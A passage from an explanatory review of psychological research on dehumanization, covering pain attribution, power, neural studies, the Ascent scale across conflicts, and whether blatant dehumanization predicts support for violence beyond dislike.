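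Trawalter and colleagues think that the American bias comes largely from beliefs about hardship. In an experiment with 104 people, participants thought the Black person had led a less privileged life, and they expected people who seemed less privileged to feel less pain. Once the researchers took perceived privilege into account, race no longer predicted the pain ratings. Participants seem to have assumed that hardship toughens people. The analysis is correlational, but if this explanation is right, people can expect Black people to feel less pain without thinking that they lack the capacity for it.

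It also conflicts with moral typecasting, which predicts that people who have suffered will seem more sensitive. Gray and Wegner found that participants thought an orphan could withstand less torture than a Red Cross pilot, but the orphan was eleven and the pilot was a grown man. People may regard a child in trouble as fragile and an adult who has survived years of trouble as tough. If so, low status alone does not determine whether others overestimate or underestimate someone's pain. A group reputed to be dangerous would probably seem insensitive on either account, because typecasting also predicts that people who do harm will seem less sensitive.

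### Power over others and using them

People can also overlook a mind that they would acknowledge at once if asked. In *The humanity inventory*, Lantos and Harris (2021) define dehumanization as this failure to attribute a mind spontaneously, and note that it can happen in everyday situations. A commuter who steps around a man asleep on the pavement, for example, may hold no opinion about the man's inner life. This differs from believing that someone has less of a mind, although many experiments cannot distinguish the two.

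Power is one suspected cause of dehumanization. Lammers and Stapel (2011), in *Power Increases Dehumanization*, reported that people who felt powerful credited others with fewer human qualities. They argued that this helps powerful people make hard decisions. The finding needs independent support because, as the blog Replication Index mentions, Stapel fabricated data, though this does not prove that he did so in this study. According to FORRT's *Differentiating Social and Personal Power*, a 2019 replication of another power study he co-authored partly reproduced its effects on stereotyping but not on behavior.

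*Less Power = Less Human?* (Gwinn, Judd and Park, 2013) reports a test that did not involve Stapel. The researchers gave people more or less power over one another in the laboratory and found that participants attributed fewer uniquely human traits to those with less power. Random assignment rules out the possibility that the people in charge were already more dismissive of others. But trait ratings cannot show whether participants thought their subordinates were less capable.

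Trawalter and colleagues asked 245 participants to imagine that a man or woman in a photograph was their subordinate, equal or boss at work. In the subordinate role, the person's daily tasks were under the participant's control, and the participant had a say in their pay and promotion. Participants then rated how much it would hurt the person to staple their own hand by accident. They expected a subordinate to feel less pain than a boss, whatever the person's race, but the effect was small, accounting for about 3% of the variation in ratings. It became only marginally significant when the researchers included everyone they had excluded.

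The ratings for equals were about as low as those for subordinates, so participants may have credited the boss with extra sensitivity. If so, having power over someone did not lower their estimate of that person's sensitivity. The researchers suggest that equals also seemed low in status because they were described as both answering to a manager. Together, the experiments make an effect of power plausible, but they are too few and too different from one another to establish its size.

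Powerful people often also use others for their own ends, and researchers have found it hard to isolate the effect of using others. *Power and the Objectification of Social Targets* (Gruenfeld and colleagues, 2008) reports six studies in which power made people's attraction to others depend more on how useful those others were to their goals. This shows what powerful people attend to, but not that they think a useful person has less of a mind. A manager who wants the best programmer on her team, for example, has to think about what that programmer can do.

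*Assigning Economic Value to People Results in Dehumanization Brain Response* (Harris and colleagues, 2014) provides the closest evidence, and Lantos and Harris cite it for the claim that labor markets may promote dehumanization. The researchers scanned the brains of participants who put prices on other people in a simulated labor market. They interpreted weaker activity in regions involved in thinking about people as dehumanization, which is an uncertain inference. The reverse effect is better supported. FORRT's *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence* lists a successful 2024 replication of research in which dehumanizing victims increased support for harming them for gain. That research does not show whether exploiting people makes their minds seem smaller.

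### Disgust and the cost of caring

Harris and Fiske (2006) made the brain-scan method influential with *Dehumanizing the Lowest of the Low*. They started from the idea that people judge social groups by warmth (whether the group has good intentions) and competence. The rich, for example, tend to seem competent but cold. Harris and Fiske predicted that people would dehumanize only groups they rated low on both, such as drug addicts and the homeless.

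Ten participants looked at 48 photographs of people from different groups while a scanner measured their brain activity. The medial prefrontal cortex, a region involved in thinking about other people, responded to every kind of group except those seen as low in both warmth and competence. Photographs of these groups instead activated the insula and amygdala, a pattern the researchers associated with disgust. Twelve other participants looked at objects, which did not activate the medial prefrontal cortex either.

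The scans cannot establish that participants saw homeless people as objects. The medial prefrontal cortex also responds when people think about themselves or about how much they value something, so weaker activity could mean that participants were less interested or wanted to look away. With ten participants, a response could also easily have been present but too weak to detect. Even if participants were not thinking about the homeless person's mind at that moment, they may still have believed that the person had an ordinary mind.

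*Social Groups That Elicit Disgust Are Differentially Processed in mPFC* (Harris and Fiske, 2007), a follow-up by the same researchers, supports this more cautious reading. It again found a weaker response to the low-warmth, low-competence groups, but activity in the region increased when participants had to judge what food the person in the photograph would like. If participants had believed that homeless people have no preferences, this question would not have removed that belief. The result suggests that participants had not been paying attention to the person's mind, and that a simple question was enough to change this.

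Some people may avoid paying attention to others' suffering because they expect it to hurt. Cameron, Harris and Payne (2016), in *The Emotional Cost of Humanity*, found that participants credited a stigmatized person in need, such as a drug addict, with less of a mind when they expected helping to be emotionally exhausting. In this account people are protecting themselves, and someone who could easily imagine the addict's suffering might be the most eager to avoid thinking about it. Evidence from medicine is broadly consistent with this. Lantos and Harris cite research suggesting that doctors and nurses need some distance from their patients to work effectively, and may burn out without it.

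The explanation is plausible, but the direct evidence comes from a few experiments on how people react to written descriptions. A nurse who keeps her distance may also be managing her own feelings while fully recognizing how much her patient is suffering. Broader evidence on how people turn their attention away from suffering belongs to the study of sympathy.

### Hearing a voice, and moving at a human speed

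People infer minds from outward signs such as speech, so they can underestimate a mind when those signs are missing. In *The Sound of Intellect*, Schroeder and Epley (2015) had people acting as employers watch, hear or read job candidates' pitches. These evaluators judged the candidates more intelligent, thoughtful and competent when they heard the pitch than when they read it, and so did professional recruiters. Adding video to the sound made no difference. The effect also appeared when other people read written pitches aloud, so the extra content of spontaneous speech cannot fully explain it.

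In *The Humanizing Voice*, Schroeder, Kardas and Epley (2017) applied the idea to political opponents. In three experiments, participants attributed more uniquely human mental capacities to someone they disagreed with when they heard the person's opinion instead of reading it. A fourth experiment suggested that cues in the sound of speech contribute to the effect. The evidence for voice is among the stronger for the conditions covered here, since the result held across different speakers, topics and kinds of listener. But most of it comes from one group of researchers and mainly concerns agency, so hearing an opponent may make them seem more thoughtful without making their pain seem more real.

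Speed of movement also affects whether people recognize a mind. Morewedge, Preston and Wegner (2007), in *Timescale Bias in the Attribution of Mind*, reported four studies in which participants attributed more intention, thought, consciousness and intelligence to humans, animals, robots and animated figures that moved at about the natural speed of human beings than to those that moved much faster or slower. A sloth may therefore seem unintelligent partly because it moves slowly.

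The studies used a range of targets, so the result is unlikely to depend on one odd animation, but a single research team ran all four. They also tested visible movement, which differs from the pace of a life or a conversation. Applying the results to a fast-thinking AGI judging humans who seem almost motionless requires a large extrapolation. Applying them to human groups does too, because most people move at much the same speed and no exploited population lives on a far slower timescale than its rulers.

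## Measuring blatant dehumanization with the Ascent scale

The questionnaires described so far cover particular emotions, traits or mental capacities. In *The Ascent of Man*, Kteily and colleagues instead used the Ascent scale to ask people directly how human various groups seem. Many researchers have since adopted the scale.

### The picture and the score

Participants see a drawing of five figures in a row, from an ape-like ancestor on all fours to an upright modern human. A spear over the shoulder represents early culture. Participants read that some people seem highly evolved while others seem no different from lower animals. They then place the average member of each group on a slider from 0, at the ape-like end, to 100, at the human end. The researchers used plain silhouettes so that dark hair or skin on the early figures would not remind participants of dark-skinned people. They also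 gave the scale without instructions to 96 people, whose ratings were nearly the same, so the remark about lower animals probably did not give participants the idea.

The drawing misrepresents evolution, which branches rather than progressing toward modern humans. No living human group is more evolved than another. But the drawing reflects a popular idea of advancement, in which each figure is superior to the one before it in intelligence and culture.

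The usual score is a participant's rating of the ingroup minus their rating of the outgroup. Bruneau and Kteily (2017), in *The enemy as animal*, used it in a survey of 521 Israelis during the 2014 Gaza war. Participants rated Israelis about 81 on average and Palestinians 41.21, an average gap of 39.81 points. The gap was above 40 for half of the sample and above 69 for a quarter. The average rating of Palestinians was below the scale's midpoint, closer to the ape-like figure than to the modern human.

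The gap doesn't show how high or low the two ratings are, so a person who rates the groups 100 and 60 gets the same score as a person who rates them 60 and 20. Some researchers therefore also analyze the rating of the outgroup by itself, and Kteily and colleagues report that their main results were the same either way.

### The seven original studies

Kteily and colleagues tested the scale in the United States, Britain and Hungary. In the first study, 172 Americans rated 13 groups. They gave Americans an average rating of 91.5 and put Europeans, Japanese people and Australians within two points of that. They rated Chinese people 3.1 points below Americans, South Koreans 4.7, Mexican immigrants 7.9, Arabs 10.6 and Muslims 14.0.

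The table gives the main target group in each study. The median is the middle participant's gap, and the paper does not report it for the first study.

| Participants | Group rated | Average gap | Median gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 172 Americans | Muslims | 14.0 | – |
| 130 Americans | Arabs | 10.6 | 0 |
| 160 Americans | Arabs | 9.4 | 0 |
| 345 Americans, after the Boston Marathon bombing | Arabs | 15.6 | 0 |
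| 128 British people, after the Woolwich murder | Muslims | 21.0 | 2.5 |
| 906 Hungarians | Roma | 29.0 | 20 |
| 300 Americans | Members of ISIS | 37.0 | 29 |

In all three American samples that rated Arabs, at least half of the participants placed Arabs no lower than Americans. The average gaps came from a minority who rated Arabs much lower, so a 10-point gap does not mean that the typical American in these studies thought Arabs slightly less human. In a representative online sample in Hungary, low ratings were much more common, and the Roma received an average of only about 50 out of 100.

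The results for ISIS, the extremist group that was then beheading hostages, show that people can detest a group without giving it a low Ascent rating. On a separate scale of warm and cold feelings, participants rated ISIS 69 points colder than Americans on average. Yet at least a quarter of participants rated ISIS as high as Americans or higher on the Ascent scale.

### Comparison with subtle and implicit measures

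The second study compared the Ascent scale with older measures. The 130 participants who rated Arabs also rated how well various emotions and traits described Arabs and Americans, then took an implicit test of how quickly they paired Arab or American names with words for animals or humans. The Ascent gap correlated only weakly with infrahumanization (r = 0.20) and with the denial of human nature traits (0.30), and hardly at all with the denial of uniquely human traits (−0.08) or the implicit test (0.11). People who openly rate a group as less evolved therefore do not reliably deny it emotions such as hope or regret.

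The researchers next compared how well each measure predicted attitudes. In one task, participants divided a limited number of visas among applicants from five regions or ethnic groups. Participants whose Ascent gap was one standard deviation larger gave Arabs a share of visas about 0.40 standard deviations smaller, after adjustment for the other measures. The corresponding difference for infrahumanization was 0.21. Among the Hungarians, a larger Ascent gap was associated with less support for public spending on integrating the Roma (0.35 standard deviations, compared with 0.13 for infrahumanization).

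The implicit test did not predict any of the attitudes toward Arabs once the researchers controlled for the other measures. It was more useful when participants rated Black Americans, Hispanic Americans or Chinese people. Kteily and colleagues suggest that indirect tests may work better for groups that people are reluctant to disparage openly.

Ascent ratings were also fairly stable. Four months later, 57 of the participants who had rated Arabs completed the measures again. Their two Ascent scores correlated at 0.60, compared with 0.46 for infrahumanization, 0.24 for human nature traits and −0.02 for uniquely human traits. This makes the comparison between the scales somewhat unfair, because a score that is unrelated to the same person's score four months later is unlikely to predict anything else about that person. The failure of the trait questionnaires may reflect poor measurement, so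 it does not show that subtle dehumanization has no effects.

The Ascent scale had the closest link to support for hierarchy. Psychologists call a preference for hierarchy between groups social dominance orientation, and one part of the questionnaire for it contains statements such as "Superior groups should dominate inferior groups". Across 1,669 participants, agreement with these statements correlated at 0.41 with the Ascent gap and at 0.15 with infrahumanization. Some of this link may come from the design of the scale, because a picture that ranks its figures suits people who already think groups can be ranked. General empathy, measured by how tender and concerned for the unfortunate people said they were, had no measurable relation to Ascent ratings in the first study.

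The scale also overlaps considerably with dislike. In the five studies that measured prejudice, prejudice correlated with the Ascent gap at 0.38 to 0.57, higher than most of the correlations between the Ascent scale and the other measures of dehumanization.

### After the Boston and Woolwich attacks

On April 15, 2013, two bombs exploded at the Boston Marathon. Kteily and colleagues had collected Ascent ratings from 420 Americans about two months earlier. The average gap between the ratings of Americans and Arabs was 10.77 points then, and 15.58 in a survey 11 to 16 days after the bombing. Six months later, in the second study, it was back to about 10. Infrahumanization did not change significantly. The bombers were not Arabs, although many people had at first assumed they were.

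The rise was statistically significant but small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. The researchers surveyed different people each time, so differences between the samples could account for part of the rise. Some participants had also read a passage about growing threats to American security about a week earlier, as part of an unrelated experiment.

Most of the rise came from higher ratings of Americans rather than lower ratings of Arabs. If someone rated Americans 90 and Arabs 80 before the bombing, then 95 and 80 after it, the gap would grow from 10 to 15 even though their rating of Arabs stayed the same. The result therefore fits a surge of national pride at least as well as increased dehumanization of Arabs. Participants who suspected Islamic terrorism did rate Arabs lower (r = −0.33), but they may have done so before the bombing too.

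There is no evidence that dehumanization of Muslims rose after the Woolwich attack. Two British converts to Islam murdered the soldier Lee Rigby there in May 2013, and the researchers surveyed 128 non-Muslim British citizens two to five days later. The average gap between their ratings of British people and Muslims was large, at 21 points, but the researchers had no earlier British ratings to compare it with, so it could have been just as large before the murder.

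### Israelis and Palestinians in 2014

In the original studies, every group that did the rating was more powerful than the groups it rated low. The Gaza war allowed Bruneau and Kteily to test whether people also dehumanize those who have power over them. About two weeks after the Israeli survey, they surveyed 354 Palestinians in the West Bank, recruited by text message. The participants rated Israelis 45.03 on average, 37.03 points lower than they rated Palestinians.

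The paper's title calls this dehumanization "symmetric", meaning that the average gaps were similar in the two samples and had similar links to hostility. In both samples, people with larger gaps felt more hatred and anger toward the other side and less guilt about their own side's conduct. They were also less hopeful about peace and less willing to negotiate. "Symmetric" does not mean that the two sides were equally strong or had suffered equally, and both samples agreed that Israel was more powerful.

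Although the averages were similar, the Palestinian participants were more divided about Israelis than the Israeli participants were about Palestinians. A quarter of the Palestinian participants had gaps of nearly 88 points or more, close to the maximum, while another quarter had a gap of zero or less. The Israeli ratings were much less spread out, with a standard deviation of 35, against 52 for the Palestinians.

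The surveys are strong evidence against the idea that only the powerful dehumanize. Power may still have some effect, because within each sample the people who thought their own side more powerful had somewhat larger gaps (r = 0.14 among Israelis and 0.27 among Palestinians). Bruneau and Kteily suspect that the ratings depended most on how brutal each side thought the other was. A Palestinian could accept that Israel is richer and has better technology and still rate Israelis low for bombing Gaza. If they are right, many of the low ratings were moral condemnation.

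Neither sample was a probability sample, so the figures do not describe Israelis or Palestinians in general. The researchers also had no peacetime ratings from the same people, so they could not tell how much of the gap came from the war.

### Separating low ratings from dislike

People don't always give the group they like best the highest rating on the Ascent scale, so the scale measures more than dislike. Bruneau, Kteily and Laustsen (2018), in *The Unique Effects of Blatant Dehumanization on Attitudes and Behavior*, surveyed 1,307 people in the Czech Republic, 502 in Hungary, 1,049 in Spain and 934 in Greece during the European refugee crisis. Low ratings of Muslim refugees were common. But although people felt warmer toward their own nation than toward any other group, they rated several high-status outgroups as equally or more "evolved and civilized". Czechs and Hungarians, for example,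 readily reported disliking Germans but rated them at least as high as themselves.

This is good evidence that the scale measures something other than dislike. It also gives reason to doubt that a rating below 100 always means the rater sees the group as less than human. A Hungarian who rates Germans above Hungarians probably does not think his own family is less than fully human. He more likely means that Germany is richer or better run.

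Bruneau, Jacoby and colleagues (2018), in *Denying Humanity*, looked for the same separation in the brain. They scanned 24 adults from the Boston area who rated ten targets, including Americans, Muslims, homeless people, toddlers, robots, puppies and rats. Participants rated each target on four scales from 0 to 20: the Ascent scale, a thermometer for liking, how similar the group was to themselves, and how varied its members were.

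Activity in part of the left inferior frontal cortex increased as Ascent ratings fell, but only while participants were using the Ascent scale. Activity in the posterior cingulate cortex tracked only liking. Participants' ratings also differed between the two judgements. They liked puppies slightly more than Americans (15.5 against 15.0) but placed them far lower on the Ascent scale (6.4 against 17.9).

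The study had few participants, and the contrast between people and animals accounted for much of the result. In the frontal region, the difference between low-status groups (Muslims, Roma and homeless people) and high-status groups (Americans, Europeans and surgeons) was only marginally significant. Bruneau and colleagues think the region may be involved in judging social rank. The scans therefore support a distinction between ranking a group low and disliking it, but they cannot show that participants doubted anyone's humanity.

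Harris and Fiske had found a weak medial prefrontal response to homeless people and drug addicts. In the scans, activity in nearly the same place correlated with how similar participants thought a group was to themselves, though only by a more lenient statistical standard, and it did not correlate with Ascent ratings. Harris and Fiske's participants may therefore have responded weakly because these people seemed unlike them.

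### What respondents take the picture to mean

Bruneau and colleagues think that most respondents use the picture as a metaphor for superiority in morality, "civilization" or mental capacity. Few are likely to believe that some living peoples are an earlier species. Because the metaphor has several meanings, the same rating can reflect quite different judgements. If three people each give a foreign country's inhabitants 60, one might be thinking of the country's lack of industry, another of its table manners and the third of its treatment of prisoners. The Israeli survey made metaphorical readings easier by asking how "evolved and civilized" each group was.

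The participants in the brain study rated toddlers 11.4 out of 20, about the same as robots (11.0) and well below homeless people (15.8) and Muslims (16.7). They seem to have read the picture as a scale of maturity or competence, since they presumably did not think that toddlers belong to another species or deserve less protection than surgeons. A low rating can therefore reflect an accurate view of someone's abilities.

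In the ISIS study, participants with larger Ascent gaps were more likely to describe members of ISIS as immature and irresponsible (r = 0.43), irrational (0.41) and primitive (0.39). Larger gaps were less strongly linked to seeing them as lacking emotion and warmth (0.22), and hardly at all to seeing them as passive. A low rating therefore seems closer to denying a group agency than to denying it experience. However, ISIS is an extreme target, and none of the items asked whether its members could feel pain or fear. A low Ascent rating by itself is weak evidence of whether the respondent thinks a group can suffer.

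The form of the question also affects the answers. In Markowitz and Slovic's (2021) research on Mexican immigrants, participants who had to choose one of the five figures dehumanized less than those who used the slider. If the figures are evenly spaced, a 10-point gap is at most about half the distance from one figure to the next. Some people who move the slider down a little may be unwilling to say that the group resembles an earlier figure. But ratings stayed much the same when Izydorczak, Grzyb and Dolinski (2022) varied where the slider started and whether groups appeared together or one at a time.

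### The other groups on the page

Researchers often add "filler" groups to hide which comparison interests them. Johnson and Obhi (2023), in *Salience Matters*, tested whether the choice of fillers changes the ratings. Canadian students rated Arabs as part of one of three lists. The other groups on the first list were mostly Western, such as Germans, Swedes and Australians. About half of those on the second list were groups that often face prejudice, as were nearly all of those on the third, including Somalis, Afghans and Syrians.

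In a preregistered study of 180 students, every list included Canadians, and the filler groups had no significant effect. In a second study, of 176 students, the researchers left Canadians out, and participants rated Arabs lower when the other groups were all Western than when Arabs appeared among groups that face prejudice. The lists accounted for about 7% of the variation in ratings.

The effect matters most for studies that omit the respondents' own group, since the usual gap score requires respondents to rate that group. But the first study had only about 60 students per list and could have missed a smaller effect. Johnson and Obhi also point out that a person who truly sees Arabs as less than human should rate them that way whichever other groups are on the list. They suggest that students may have been rating groups by social and political advancement.

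Their result also makes the comparison between Israelis and Palestinians somewhat less certain. The list that Israelis rated included Hamas, residents of Gaza and Arab citizens of Israel, while the list that Palestinians rated included Israeli settlers and Israeli peace activists. Each list included the respondents' own group, which probably limited the effect, but nobody has tested how much the other groups on each list affected the two averages.

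## Whether dehumanization predicts support for violence better than dislike does

People who place a group near the ape-like end of the Ascent scale usually also dislike that group. A respondent who hates Russian soldiers might drag the slider down to 20 because that is the harshest answer available, without doubting that the soldiers are human. If most low ratings are given for this reason, the scale is only another measure of hatred, and its link with support for violence shows only that people want to harm those they hate. To rule this out, researchers have to measure dislike too, and check whether dehumanization still predicts support for violence among people who dislike a group equally.

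### The 1975 shock experiment

The best-known early experiment did not separate dehumanization from dislike. Bandura, Underwood and Fromson (1975) had participants punish groups of strangers with what they believed were electric shocks. Participants gave stronger shocks to a group described as a "rotten, animalistic bunch" than to one described neutrally. They were also harsher when they shared responsibility for the punishment.

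However, "rotten" is an insult. Landry, Ghezae and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Uniquely Powerful Impact of Explicit, Blatant Dehumanization* that the description presumably made participants dislike the group, and that the researchers did not account for this. A better test would have included a group described as dishonest and spiteful, which are human faults. If participants had disliked that group just as much but given it weaker shocks, dislike could not have explained the difference.

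### Combining the earlier studies

Landry and colleagues began with a meta-analysis of 120 studies and 128,022 participants, from 88 papers and data sets. They included only blatant dehumanization, which most studies measured with the Ascent scale, alone or combined with other ratings. They defined dislike broadly, to include cold feelings, hatred, and prejudices such as homophobia. The outcome was usually approval of violence such as torture or killing.

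Support for violence had an average correlation of 0.35 with dehumanization and 0.16 with dislike. Dehumanization and dislike correlated with each other at 0.40. When the researchers put both into one statistical model, dehumanization had a coefficient of 0.30 and dislike had a coefficient of 0.04, which was indistinguishable from zero. If two people dislike a group equally but one scores a standard deviation higher on dehumanization, the model predicts that this person's support for violence will be 0.30 standard deviations higher.

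The three correlations show why dislike drops out. Suppose dislike had no connection of its own with support for violence. It would still correlate with it at about 0.40 × 0.35 = 0.14, because people who dislike a group also tend to dehumanize it. The actual correlation is 0.16, which leaves only 0.02 for dislike to explain. If dehumanization had no connection of its own, its correlation would be about 0.40 × 0.16 = 0.06, far below the actual 0.35. Dividing what is left over by 1 − 0.40² gives the coefficients:

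- Dehumanization: (0.35 − 0.06) / 0.84 ≈ 0.34
- Dislike: (0.16 − 0.14) / 0.84 ≈ 0.02

The published coefficients differ slightly because the joint model used a different averaging method. For the separate correlations, the researchers applied a standard transformation, Fisher's z, to each result before averaging. For the joint model, they averaged the correlations directly, which gave 0.32, 0.15 and 0.38, according to the *Supplemental Material for The Uniquely Powerful Impact of Explicit, Blatant Dehumanization*. With these values, the same arithmetic gives 0.31 and 0.03, which match the published figures to within rounding.

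Dehumanization also remained a predictor when the researchers controlled for aggressiveness, authoritarianism, conservatism, hostile personality traits or a preference for hierarchy between groups. The preference for hierarchy was about as strong a predictor as dehumanization, with coefficients of 0.26 and 0.25 respectively. The two often go together, and a review of 96 studies from 2021 to 2025 also linked them, according to the University of Minnesota's *Jeffry Simpson on the Perpetration of Dehumanization*.

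### Mild dislike and hatred

The critics' objection is about hatred, but 63% of the dislike results in the meta-analysis came from milder measures, such as how cold people felt toward a group. The type of measure made a large difference to the results.

| Measure of dislike | Correlation with support for violence |
|---|---|
| General negative feeling, such as coldness | 0.09 |
| Intense emotions, such as anger and hatred | 0.25 |
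| Prejudiced attitudes | 0.33 |

Prejudice predicted support for violence almost as well as dehumanization did. If every study had measured prejudice, and the correlation between the two had still been 0.40, the coefficients would have been about 0.26 for dehumanization and 0.23 for prejudice. Landry and colleagues acknowledge that the meta-analysis is a limited test because the measures were mild.

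Studies of political opponents, such as Democrats and Republicans, also lower the average for dislike. In those studies, dislike had almost no correlation with support for violence (0.01), compared with 0.21 to 0.25 for every other kind of target. Many people dislike the other party without wanting anyone hurt. Dehumanization did predict support for violence against political opponents (0.26), though less strongly than it did for wartime or national enemies (0.43).

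Of the 88 records, 41 were the team's own data sets, mostly unpublished. Including unpublished data helps prevent a bias toward striking results, but it also gives a lot of weight to one team's choice of questions and targets. Without the team's unpublished data, the correlation for dislike rose from 0.16 to 0.22, while the one for dehumanization hardly changed. By the arithmetic above, the coefficients would then be about 0.32 for dehumanization and 0.09 for dislike, so the team's own data do not account for the main result. But 97% of the results came from the United States, Britain and Germany, so they provide little evidence about people elsewhere.

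The meta-analysis cannot show that dehumanization predicts violent acts. In their public request for data, *Meta-analysis of the dehumanisation literature*, Landry, Van Den Noortgate and Ragnhildstveit asked for studies of actual violence as well as support for it. For studies of aggressive behavior or past violence, the average correlation was 0.13 for dehumanization and 0.32 for dislike, the reverse of the main finding. These estimates are too imprecise to show which predicts better, since the margin of error for dehumanization runs from −0.49 to 0.67. Webber (2014) had warned in a doctoral thesis that earlier research left the link between dehumanization and observed behavior uncertain.

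### Seven samples in four conflicts

Landry and colleagues then surveyed 3,773 people, using much stronger measures of dislike. Participants rated their contempt, anger, disgust and hatred toward a group, and how immoral and unintelligent they thought its members were. Americans rated Islamic terrorists, Russian soldiers and pedophiles. Russians and Ukrainians rated each other during their war, Israelis and Palestinians about a month after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, and Indian Hindus and Muslims in March 2024.

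The table compares the coefficient for dehumanization with the largest coefficient for any measure of dislike in the same model.

| Participants | Dehumanization | Strongest measure of dislike |
|---|---|---|
| 396 Americans | 0.36 | 0.21 (intense emotions) |
| 548 Russians | 0.25 | 0.20 (intense emotions) |
| 534 Ukrainians | 0.40 | 0.23 (intense emotions) |
| 900 Israelis | 0.31 | 0.20 (immorality) |
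| 426 Palestinians | 0.35 | 0.16 (unintelligence) |
| 484 Indian Hindus | 0.14 | 0.24 (general dislike and immorality, each) |
| 485 Indian Muslims | 0.25 | 0.27 (intense emotions) |

Dehumanization predicted support for violence in all seven samples, even after the researchers controlled for hatred. This is the best evidence that blatant dehumanization is not just dislike. Phillips similarly found in four studies (*Normative dehumanization and the ordinary concept of a true human*, 2023) that denying that people are "truly" human is distinct from disliking them and predicts hostility independently of dislike.

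The surveys are less convincing on whether dehumanization is the stronger predictor. Landry and colleagues compared it with one other measure at a time. It was significantly stronger in 38 of 55 comparisons, with no significant difference in the rest. But the measures of dislike overlap heavily, since someone who hates a group will probably also call it immoral. The model therefore splits the influence of dislike among several coefficients, which makes each one look small.

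Adding the coefficients for the different measures of dislike gives a fairer comparison with dehumanization. In the combined samples, dehumanization had a coefficient of 0.31, and the four measures of dislike had coefficients of 0.03, 0.19, 0.08 and 0.09. For a person one standard deviation above average on all four, the model predicts support for violence 0.39 standard deviations higher. Dislike as a whole therefore seems to matter about as much as dehumanization.

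The Palestinian result is the least secure. Of 2,437 people who responded, 83% dropped out or were excluded. The researchers found no sign that age, education or ties to Gaza affected who remained, but 1,319 people had left before answering those questions. Most of those who remained lived in Jordan, and only 2% lived in the Palestinian territories. People who finish a distressing survey during a bombing campaign may also differ in unmeasured ways from those who give up.

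### Whether people mean it literally

In every sample except the Palestinian one, the researchers also reminded participants who had rated a group at 70 or below of that rating. They then asked whether it was a metaphor for some other attitude, or whether the participant believed "in some sense" that the group was truly less than human. Of the 1,180 people who had given such ratings, 59% said they meant it literally.

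Among people who gave low ratings, the proportion who said they meant them literally ranged from 42% of Russians to 67% of Ukrainians. Only the Ukrainian sample had a clear majority after correction for the number of tests. Ukrainians also made up about a third of those asked, and without them the overall figure would be about 54%. A more cautious summary is that roughly half said they meant their low ratings literally.

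Among participants with the same levels of dehumanization and dislike, those who said they meant their ratings literally scored 0.41 points higher on a seven-point scale of support for violence. Their answers therefore seem to provide some information that the slider ratings didn't. However, participants had answered the questions about violence just beforehand, and someone who has just agreed to killing prisoners might insist that he meant his low rating literally to avoid seeming inconsistent.

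It is also unclear what "literally" meant to participants. Asked to explain, some wrote that the group was too evil to belong to the human species, and others that its members acted on impulse or had lost the ability to think. Few of these explanations are biological claims, and many fit the moral sense of "human" that Phillips distinguishes from the biological one. Smith (2025) argues in *Real Dehumanization* that people who dehumanize others cannot help recognizing them as human, and so see them as both fully human and fully subhuman. If he is right, asking people to choose between "fully human" and "less than human" forces some of them to report only one of the two views they hold.

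The explanation that a group is "brainwashed" denies its members agency, but calling them evil need not deny them any mental capacity. Landry and colleagues think blatant dehumanization promotes violence. They suspect that much of the wider dispute arises because scholars who doubt this often use "dehumanization" to mean overlooking someone's mind.

### What the questions about violence measure

Landry and colleagues asked each sample different questions about violence. Israelis and Palestinians said whether they would support killing everyone on the other side. Russians and Ukrainians answered twelve questions about war crimes against soldiers and civilians, which the researchers averaged into one score. Hindus and Muslims were asked only about killing extremists of the other religion.

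*Conceptualizing and Measuring Support for Collective Violence* (Abou-Ismail, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to think these differences matter. The researchers developed a questionnaire with 3,758 participants in Lebanon, Turkey and the Syrian diaspora, partly to find out whether people judge mild and severe acts differently. Contrary to some earlier theories, answers grouped by the target of the violence rather than its severity. People who thought insulting ordinary members of another sect was justified also tended to think the same of hitting them or damaging their cars. Attitudes toward acts against leaders formed a separate group.

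The finding suggests that averaging questions about different targets can hide differences in opinion, although it is an imperfect test of severity because the items about leaders in the first version were mild, such as cursing politicians or hanging effigies of them. It may also help explain the low coefficient among Hindus, who rated Muslims in general but answered questions about killing Muslim extremists. A person can want extremists dead while regarding most Muslims as fully human. Landry and colleagues suggest that the caste system might be responsible. The mismatch in the questions is a simpler explanation, but it cannot fully account for the result, because Muslims answered equivalent questions and had a coefficient of 0.25.

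The 2025 paper argues that dehumanization is especially important for extreme violence. In the meta-analysis, dehumanization correlated at 0.13 with support for minor harm and at 0.37 with support for killing, while dislike correlated at 0.22 with support for minor harm and at 0.13 with support for killing. This pattern fits the argument, but the differences between levels of severity were not statistically significant for either predictor.

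If some people choose the most extreme answer to any question about an enemy, that habit alone would produce a correlation between dehumanization and support for violence. For example, Americans rated how much they wanted to "wipe" a group "off this world". Someone who agrees may be venting, as may someone who puts a group at the bottom of the Ascent scale. Controlling for hatred reduces this concern but can't remove it, because the hatred questions don't offer equally shocking answers.

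### Experiments that lower dehumanization

Surveys cannot show that dehumanization causes support for violence, so Landry and colleagues also ran an experiment with 753 Americans. Making people more hateful would have been unethical, so they tried to reduce dehumanization instead. About half of the participants read a news article about Russian soldiers who had disobeyed orders or regretted the invasion of Ukraine, and watched videos of soldiers expressing guilt. The others saw neither. All participants then rated Russian soldiers and said whether they would support Ukrainian war crimes against them, such as executing prisoners.

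Average support for war crimes was 1.85 out of 7 among those who saw the material and 2.44 among those who did not. The material lowered dehumanization by 0.48 standard deviations and general dislike by 1.05. If support for war crimes followed whichever attitude changed most, dislike would explain it better than dehumanization would.

The researchers used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the effect ran through each attitude. This method multiplies the material's effect on an attitude by how strongly that attitude predicts support for war crimes when the others are held constant. For dehumanization, the result is roughly 0.48 × 0.51, or 0.24 standard deviations. The estimates for intense emotions and unintelligence were smaller, and the one for immorality was indistinguishable from zero. The estimate for general dislike had the opposite sign, because people who felt colder toward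 the soldiers were slightly less supportive of war crimes once the other attitudes were held constant. This odd result is probably a side effect of putting several overlapping measures of dislike into one model.

Random assignment is good evidence that the material changed people's attitudes and lowered their support for war crimes. But the 0.51 is a correlation between participants' own answers, as in the surveys, so the experiment does not isolate dehumanization as the cause. The material also gave people another reason to oppose executing prisoners. Someone who learns that a soldier refused to advance or is ashamed of having fought has less reason to want him punished, even if she never doubted that he was human. Landry and colleagues controlled for dislike, but they recognize that an unmeasured factor could have changed both attitudes. Comparing this material with an article that made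 soldiers seem human but not remorseful would help separate the explanations.

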